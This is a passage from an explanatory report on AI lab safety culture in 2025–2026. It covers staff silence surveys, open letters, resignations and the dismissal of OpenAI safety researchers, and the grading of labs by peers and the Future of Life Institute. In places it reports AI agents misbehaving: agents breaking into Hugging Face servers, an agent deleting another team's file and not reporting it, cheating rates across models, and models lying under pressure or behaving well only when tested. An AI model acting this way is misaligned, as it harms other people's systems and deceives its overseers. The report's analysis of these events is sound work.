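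This is plausible, but none of the career changes Sun describes involves someone who gave up safety work for fear of being called a doomer. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to work at AI labs. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs. These people were choosing between a lab and independent work, not between capabilities and safety, and Sun thinks they mainly wanted a financial stake.

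### Which safety work earns respect

Sun thinks technical safety research is partly protected from the stigma. Some of the scientists behind AI's biggest breakthroughs, such as Geoffrey Hinton, are also among those giving the strongest warnings about it, and she thinks this gives technical safety work "quite a lot of status" among technical researchers. That fits the theory that people copy those whose achievements they admire. Hinton earned his prestige by making AI more capable, so researchers who care mainly about capabilities have a reason to listen to him that they wouldn't have with someone known only for warnings.

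Labs also have a commercial reason to fund technical safety research. Sun points out that it is hard to sell a model that doesn't do what its users want, so labs would pay for some of this research even if nobody admired it.

She worries more about people in policy or journalism whose colleagues may mock them for taking catastrophic risk seriously. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) draws on the anthropologist Diana Forsythe to describe a similar ranking within AI research, where communities tend to value codified technical expertise above knowledge of people and their circumstances. A researcher who can demonstrate a flaw in a model may therefore be taken more seriously than one who predicts how people will misuse it.

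People who respect safety research may not respect the person who delays a launch. A researcher can publish an ingenious paper on detecting deception in AI models without delaying anyone's work.

Lab staff who look to the wider research field for esteem will find it divided over AI's risks. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answer was generally not human extinction. But the researchers were asked only for their greatest worry, so many of them may be worried about extinction too.

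Survey results can also vary widely depending on who is surveyed. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew report. Practitioners may have become more pessimistic between the two surveys, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of practitioners.

### A marketing agency's survey on silence

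In October 2026 the marketing firm Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When the agency asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

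These numbers are weak evidence. Mousicos doesn't say how many people answered, how the agency found them or whether any worked at a frontier lab. Marketing firms often publish surveys to attract press coverage, which gives them a reason to favor striking results.

People who have a relevant experience to report are also more likely to answer the survey. If 60% of AI workers had kept quiet at some point and were three times as likely as the rest to respond, 82% of respondents would say they had kept quiet.

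The headline that 82% stay silent on safety is also stronger than the question's wording supports, because an "accuracy" concern could be a worry that a sales presentation exaggerates what a product can do. If the agency put the follow-up question only to people who had kept quiet, the 42% who feared blacklisting would be about 34% of everyone surveyed.

Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it might not be unusual, and AI workers may just be behaving like other employees. *[Research Request] "Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026) cites a 2003 study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from their supervisors because they feared the social consequences.

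If the reasons given are roughly right, they are better evidence about money and reputation than about esteem. Someone on a blacklist can't get work, and someone who loses equity loses money. Neither answer shows how much people mind their colleagues thinking badly of them, which they may find harder to admit on a questionnaire.

The survey also found that 72% would support a pause on AI capabilities. Researchers could be as hopeful as those Sun met and still support a pause if it applied to everyone, because a researcher who stays because her rivals won't stop would lose that reason to continue if they did.

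### What technology workers told academics

Two academic studies from 2023 give much more detail about their methods. Their fieldwork took place largely in 2022, before the current race between frontier labs, and covered the technology industry in general, so the studies are useful mainly as history.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on making AI products fair and responsible at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded.

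The interviewees mostly found their colleagues agreeable. One, Sam, said nobody was antagonistic to her suggestions, but teams were under pressure to launch and might tell her they had no time. Managers judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and no vice president wanted to help the ethics team obstruct a launch. Some workers adapted by dropping the word "ethics" and offering to help make "a better product."

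Frequent reorganizations made this harder. An intern had three bosses in three months, and workers who relied on personal goodwill could lose the relationships they had built. The risk of speaking up fell on individuals. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics program because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle if something went wrong just before or after a launch, and he had no protection.

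In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers about any ethical concerns they had ever had at work. They recruited through Twitter, message boards, a programming website and a developer meetup, received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 respondents. They warn that the results can't show how common any concern is, because people with concerns chose to take part.

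They found that it mattered a great deal how much of the business a concern called into question.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated eagerly and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client refused a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
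| A product | Telecom software that he suspected was used for surveillance | He felt powerless because it was already in use |
| The whole business | Payday lending | He saw no point in raising it |

Pointing out a mistake in a test is routine, like reporting a bug, but asking a lab to give up a launch challenges its plans. Researchers who have only done the first could truthfully say that their lab welcomes concerns.

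Money and job security limited what many engineers felt able to do. Those with savings or no dependents found it easier to refuse, while those on work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. One interviewee in international aid said that a director who couldn't fire him because of his contract told him the sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. This was an explicit warning of the blacklisting that Movchan's respondents feared.

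#### Friendly bosses

The study's most direct evidence about esteem is that friendliness could discourage people from speaking up. One engineer found it harder to object because "the boss was a friendly chap," and another blamed the owners' attempts at bonding. A remote worker found it easier to take his concern further because he felt less connected to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

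Other participants said that trust and respect made it easier to speak, so closeness can either encourage or discourage objections. The effect probably depends on whether people expect an objection to disappoint the person they like. A close-knit lab team might be very good at catching mistakes that everyone wants to catch, but still find it painful to tell a well-liked team leader that the launch should wait.

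Admiration could have a similar effect. James-Hartree suggests that junior staff at AI safety organizations may keep quiet in front of someone whose papers they studied at university, for fear of looking naive. He invites them to take a survey on this but reports no results. If the suggestion is right, making safety researchers more prestigious would make their juniors less willing to tell them when they were wrong.

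### Do frightened people stay silent?

People's statements about speaking up can be a poor guide to what they do. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers conducted in 2024 for researchers in Oslo. More than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. The question about the feature was hypothetical, and developers might have imagined anything from a harmless security setting to mass surveillance. Some might refuse if a manager actually asked them.

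People can also speak up despite fearing the consequences. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in various industries. Fear of retaliation and social pressure were each present in between 40% and 80% of cases, and reporting harmed careers in about half. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously.

The study shows that fear is common among people who speak up, too. But it left out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't show why some people report problems and others don't. To find that out, researchers would have to start with everyone who noticed a problem and then see who reported it, as the surveys of American physicians tried to do.

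A lab's written policy doesn't show whether staff feel safe reporting problems, either. xAI promises in its safety framework that employees can report breaches anonymously without retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 75% for its speak-up culture based on such promises, while asking for more detail. The score rates the written policy, which staff may not trust.

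*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives further reasons why staff might hold back concerns, including confidentiality agreements and the money a launch can make for the whole staff. A researcher who delays a launch may cost her friends money, which gives them a reason to resent her even if they agree with her about the risk. The paper recommends private interviews that staff have good reason to believe are anonymous. An outside reviewer could compare the concerns raised in these interviews with those the lab has on file to find out how many never reached anyone who could act on them.

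## What happened when lab staff signed, resigned or were dismissed

Some lab staff have taken their concerns outside the company by signing public letters or resigning, and some have lost their jobs in disputes over what they shared. These cases show what people did, not just what they said in surveys. But a company that changes course after a protest may fear losing staff, customers or a lawsuit more than losing respect.

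### Why a lab might listen to its staff

A venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that lab researchers have more power than other technology workers because so few people can do their jobs. An accomplished technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown by early 2025, but standout researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. Labs can't quickly train new researchers because the work may require PhD-level knowledge.

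Even so, one researcher's threat to leave is unlikely to stop a launch. In a hypothetical case where losing a researcher costs a lab $50 million and delaying a launch costs $1 billion, delay is cheaper only if more than 20 researchers would otherwise leave. Scarce staff therefore have leverage mainly when they act together and the lab believes they would leave.

The Brookings author accepts that this power has limits. Executives control the huge budgets for training models, and when people resign over a lab's direction, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

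Staff can also use their scarcity simply to get paid more. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something." *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Chen promised to adjust their pay.

This leverage may not last. The leading labs think they could be close to automating AI research, and a lab that gets more of its research from AI loses less when an employee resigns.

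### Two earlier revolts

Two older protests show what staff can achieve when they do act together.

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff asked for | An end to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and a promise never to build technology for war | The return of Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had just fired, and the board's resignation |
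| What it cost them | Little for the thousands who signed a letter, and their jobs for the dozen or so who resigned | Little, since Microsoft had offered to hire them |
| What changed | Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI weapons | Altman returned within days, and most of the old board left |
| What else could explain it | The contract was small for Google, and the press coverage was bad | Staff owned shares, and Altman's removal had put a planned share sale in doubt |

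Google's staff won a real concession when the company promised not to build AI for weapons, although Google gave up little by making that promise. It dropped the promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

OpenAI's staff showed far more solidarity, but they used it to restore a chief executive rather than to make a model safer. The board had fired Altman, saying he was not consistently candid with it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit if he didn't return, and that the directors who replaced most of the old board were more business-minded. Many employees presumably admired Altman or thought the board had handled things badly, but they overrode the only people inside the company with the authority to fire him.

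When nearly everyone signs, the few who don't are conspicuous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not sign. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account that, before the company dismissed him in 2024, interviewers asked him about his activity during the board crisis and his team's loyalty to the company. If that is accurate, not joining the protest was riskier than joining it.

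### A letter that the bosses signed too

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

More than a thousand people put their names to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28. They warned that AI development might accelerate until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wanted a pause to be possible if it became necessary but, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to pause yet.

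The letter's web page lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. Signing it is therefore hardly an act of dissent for an engineer whose bosses have already signed.

Signers are also safer in large numbers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees. Suppose a letter made a company angry enough to dismiss five researchers as a warning to the rest. A lone signer would certainly lose her job, but each of 394 signers would face about a 1.3% risk of dismissal, and the company would look foolish for singling out five of them.

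For the same reason, one signature is weak evidence about the person who gave it. The letter is more useful as a way for the signers to learn about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." Common knowledge here means that everyone shares a worry and knows that the others share it. A researcher who wrongly thinks her colleagues would despise her for wanting to slow down can check whether they signed.

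No lab is known to have given up a launch because of the letter. The letter didn't call for that, and several signers explained why they wouldn't expect it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." A slowdown that binds everyone would also protect the leading labs from being overtaken, so a company could endorse the letter out of self-interest. One unwelcome consequence was that the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit over the slowdown cited the letter.

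### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) quotes his reasons in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged researchers at other labs to consider calling for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

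Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still had equity in OpenAI and, with his experience, could probably find other well-paid work, so he wasn't risking poverty. But he did give up money, and he cited this as a reason to believe him, saying he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. Bénabou and Tirole's model supports him on this point.

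Coxon had no hidden misconduct to reveal, although Axios called him a whistleblower. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared the company would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a couple of days, and two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Coxon may have made it easier for them to speak, though they weren't taking much of a risk because their chief executive had signed the July letter.

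#### Did he change what the chief executives said?

Later in September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios noted in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Much else was happening at the time, so this sequence doesn't show that one researcher's sacrifice shamed the industry's leaders into acting.

- *July.* OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face. More than a thousand lab employees signed the letter.
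- *By early September.* OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done.
- *September 6.* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favored voluntary steps to slow down, and binding rules for every company.
- *September 8.* Coxon resigned.
- *September 12.* Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, much like an employee's.

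Coxon can't have caused Pachocki's post, which came two days before Coxon's. The break-in probably influenced everyone. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the break-in contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, so his resignation and the executives' calls may both have been reactions to it. Both companies were also planning to go public, and securities rules would soon require them to tell investors about the risks.

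Chief executives did not unite behind a slowdown after two resignations earlier in the year. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a newspaper essay about its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Coxon's message was blunter than Sharma's and broader than Hitzig's, which may partly explain why executives responded differently to him. But by September AI agents had attacked real companies, which made his warning much harder to dismiss.

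Coxon probably had more effect on the timing and reach of calls for a slowdown than on what executives believed. His resignation is decent evidence that at least one researcher would make a personal sacrifice to warn the public. It is weak evidence that such a warning changes a lab's conduct, partly because calling for a slowdown is not the same as slowing down. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that in late August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

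### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Coxon chose when to leave, but on October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. A week later the three sent a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies and posted it online. The letter and their posts on X describe what each was doing and what OpenAI told them.

- *Tomek Korbak* was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
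- *Mikita Balesni* also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models possible to monitor. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies it, and says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- *Jasmine Wang* helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

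OpenAI gives a different account. It first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9, it added that it had reached this conclusion after a thorough investigation (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator.

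OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

#### What the two accounts leave open

The researchers themselves say OpenAI's complaints were about how they had handled information. The dispute is over whether they broke the rules and whether OpenAI really dismissed them for that reason. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

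Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. OpenAI hasn't specified which policies the researchers broke or how, so its account can't be checked. But employers often keep such details private for legal reasons, and OpenAI would probably stay silent whether or not it was in the right. The researchers have been much more specific, but they could choose what to include. They also write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time." When rules are changing that fast, a researcher and her manager can honestly disagree about whether she is following them.

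The three also deny things that OpenAI has not publicly accused them of. They say they were not the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI's newer models becoming harder to monitor. They mention rumors about a memo to the board and say nobody at the company ever asked them about it.

At least for Korbak and Balesni, the case involves a conflict between two audiences, outside safety researchers and their employer. Before joining OpenAI, they and Wang had started a paper with people from across the industry on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Outside safety researchers respect colleagues who share what they know, but an employer has to protect its secrets and also decides who keeps a job. A researcher can therefore act in a way her profession admires and still lose her employer's trust.

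OpenAI has dismissed people in disputed circumstances. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers the 2024 dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that a security memo he had shared with the board was the reason it fired him rather than giving him a warning. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

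The repetition is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems. Reporters are much more likely to cover the dismissal of a safety researcher than that of a salesperson, so we don't know whether safety staff lose their jobs more often than others. People who investigate dangerous incidents also handle more sensitive information than most staff, which gives them more chances to break the rules on it. But those rules would also give a company a convenient excuse to dismiss a critic.

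#### Are the remaining staff more afraid?

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned on X that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

This evidence is secondhand and comes from people who have a grievance against OpenAI. They may well be right, since they presumably still have friends there, but neither they nor the news reports name a current employee who has stayed silent as a result. Stronger evidence would be a fall in the number of concerns that staff raised internally or in their contact with evaluators, both of which OpenAI could count.

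The effect would depend on what the remaining staff believe about the dismissals, not on who was right, and a vague explanation could frighten more people than a precise one. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job for sending one particular document can avoid sending that kind of document, but if she knows only that it had something to do with talking to outsiders, she may stop talking to outsiders.

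Fortune (2024) reported that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff there who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. If he was right, the effect was temporary or didn't reach everyone, since 394 employees signed a public warning two years later. But signing a letter that the chief scientist has signed is much safer than publishing an awkward finding of one's own.

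#### What happened to their recommendations

The three asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, to protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders, with clear rules on what staff may share, and to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off. In its memo, OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

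On the first point, at least, OpenAI did what they asked. In November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Altman had already promised this on September 12, before the dismissals, so the letter did not prompt the promise. But it may have made the promise harder to drop, since several news organizations had just reported the researchers' fear that the company would drop it. Political pressure over the Hugging Face break-in would have had the same effect.

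The agreements don't show why OpenAI dismissed the three employees. A company that welcomes outside evaluators could still punish an employee for speaking to them too freely, or could have a sound reason to dismiss someone who happens to work with them.

### Do careful labs find it easier to hire?

Public disputes like these might also hurt a lab by driving people to its competitors, and some moves fit this idea. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept drawing safety researchers away from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how models respond to users' mental health problems. Jan Leike, who quit OpenAI in 2024 after running its team for controlling AI much smarter than people, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

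Safety isn't the only possible reason for these moves. Anthropic's shares were becoming extremely valuable, and researchers like to work with people they know. Departures over safety don't seem to have made OpenAI unpopular with everyone else. Platformer observed in June 2024, after several safety researchers had left, that jobs at OpenAI were still in great demand. When Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI the next year, OpenAI responded with money. So a good reputation for safety probably helps a lab recruit people who already care about safety, but these examples give little reason to think a bad one keeps other people away.

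Even if all these researchers moved for the sake of safety, the industry as a whole might be no safer, because each move makes one lab's staff more cautious and another's less so. If the most reckless lab determines how dangerous the race is, as in Polborn's model, the moves could make the race more dangerous.

### Should working at a lab be shameful?

Some people who fear advanced AI want it to be harder for all frontier labs to hire. They argue that critics can take away some of the respect that comes with a researcher's job, even though they have no control over the salary or shares. Researchers would then feel awkward telling people they meet that they work on the most powerful models.

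Supporters of shaming people who work on AI disagree about whom to include. Some would shame only those responsible for building the most powerful systems, and would spare people who work on self-driving cars or AI safety. Others would include people who are merely associated with the labs. The narrower approach is fairer, but it may be hard to maintain because most of the public can't tell what a particular employee does.

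Opponents of shaming lab staff worry that the employees most concerned about safety would probably leave first, because shame hurts most when people half agree with it. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are deeply worried about AI. If shame drove out half of the worried employees and 5% of the others, 860 people would remain, and the worried share would fall from 20% to about 12%. The lab would be smaller and slower for a while, but fewer of its people would object to a dangerous launch.

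Whether that is a bad trade depends on what worried employees achieve by staying. They can influence colleagues every day, and they are the only people who can reveal what happens inside. Skeptics reply that people who join a lab to change it often end up sharing its views, or find reasons to keep a lucrative job, and that very few will go public. Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. Korbak and Balesni were able to help outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in because they worked at OpenAI. Coxon reached a far larger audience by leaving, though he was worth listening to only because he had worked on the inside.

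It also matters whose disapproval the staff care about. Like Hume's party members, people who believe in their lab's mission may ignore outside critics. Shame might have more effect on a student who hasn't yet joined and still cares what her professors and friends think. But a lab could respond by offering her more money, and the labs have shown they will pay a great deal for the people they want.

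## What happened when labs were graded or criticized by their peers

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that leading labs usually publish with a new model. Researchers at two rival labs objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible (TechCrunch, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*).

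These critics understood the work, and they could judge xAI against the promise it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Brennan and Pettit would count them as a high-quality audience. But they worked for competitors, so xAI could dismiss them as rivals trying to make it look bad.

### What xAI did next

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. About five weeks later, on August 20, xAI published a safety framework and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card describes new safeguards, including instructions to refuse criminal requests and filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons.

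At least some of this was a change in conduct. The AI Lab Watch blog's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out. In the week after xAI published the model card, the model still answered a direct request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve gas, but by the following week it refused.

The framework required little of xAI. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI promised not to deploy one that lied on half or more of the questions in a test called MASK, which asks a model the same thing twice, once under pressure to lie and once neutrally. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no when asked neutrally, it has lied. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which was within the limit. AI Lab Watch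 objected that the limit was far too high, and that a model with dangerous aims of its own could behave honestly when it noticed a test.

A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that this wasn't a serious concern for a coding model, but the framework made no exception for coding models. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, published in The Information. If xAI had published the framework mainly to win back its peers' respect, it is odd that the company broke it so soon and showed the breach in a document they were likely to read.

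xAI might have published in August for several other reasons. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, and xAI had agreed to follow the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The framework was also about three months behind the company's own schedule. And xAI had to apologize after an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July. Peer criticism may have sped up publication, but nobody can tell by how much.

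Law explains even more of what happened later. A California statute requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. On December 30, two days before the statute took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework and declared that it complied, but kept the 50% limit on lying.

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and which now also goes by SpaceXAI, has mostly kept publishing system cards. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions that outside evaluators tested an early version of the model. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 launched in July without a card. SpaceXAI did publish a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, so either Park missed it or it came out late, as Grok 4's had.

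### How often the models cheat

Labs can also be judged by how their models behave, not only by their documents. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on tests that the labs don't run themselves. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

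| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figure for Grok 4.7 comes from a report on the results by East Money, a Chinese financial news site. It puts xAI's model far behind the best models from the two labs whose researchers had criticized xAI 17 months earlier. But Gray Swan has no score for the July 2025 version of Grok 4, so xAI may have improved since then. The results also don't closely match which labs received the most criticism, since Google has both the worst model in the table and one of the better ones.

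OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial reason to do well on this test, since their customers don't want agents deleting files.

xAI can point to better results elsewhere. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cites an outside analysis in which Grok 4.6 was the best model tested at refusing disguised requests for hazardous biological work while still completing routine tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date." Both claims could be true of a model that cheats half the time, because refusing dangerous requests and doing honest work are different skills. A lab that chooses which results to advertise can give a misleading picture without saying anything false.

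### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, tries to make such comparisons harder to avoid by grading the companies itself. In its first AI Safety Index, released in 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said at the time that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody," according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

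The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then gives each company letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The grades convert to numbers as in American schools, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and the final score is an average.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
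|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Small changes in these scores mean little. The July 2026 panel had seven members, so if one of them had graded a company a full letter lower in every area, the company's score would have dropped by about 0.14. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C that month because its score fell by 0.03. The panel's membership and the list of indicators also changed between editions.

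The larger changes don't suggest that low grades reliably shame companies into improving. DeepSeek's score rose and then lost most of the gain. xAI got an overall D in July 2025 and was advised to publish its test results and strengthen its draft framework. It did both the next month, and its risk assessment grade rose from F to D by December, but its overall grade was an F in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and nothing in its framework that connected a failed test to a deployment decision. xAI says on its web page *Trust & Safety* that it is hiring safety researchers.

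#### Meta's better grade

Meta is the best candidate for a company that responded to a bad grade, because it rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had advised Meta to share more information, including by answering the institute's survey. Meta answered the next survey, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-.

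But Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. That grade depends heavily on how models perform in safety tests, while the other two depend mostly on what a company publishes. The reviewers also thought that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. This evidence suggests that Meta improved its documents more than its conduct.

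Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can raise its grade a little by responding. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the companies' participation "shows that they care." Five of the nine companies took part in 2026, compared with five of eight, including xAI, in the previous edition. Tegmark may well know of internal discussions that outsiders don't, but participation didn't grow between the two editions.

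Publicity has sometimes changed a policy. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index noted that OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its severe limits on what former staff could say about the company. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs too. By December, Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version soon. However, publishing a policy demands less of a company than delaying a model does.

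#### Do the companies respect the graders?

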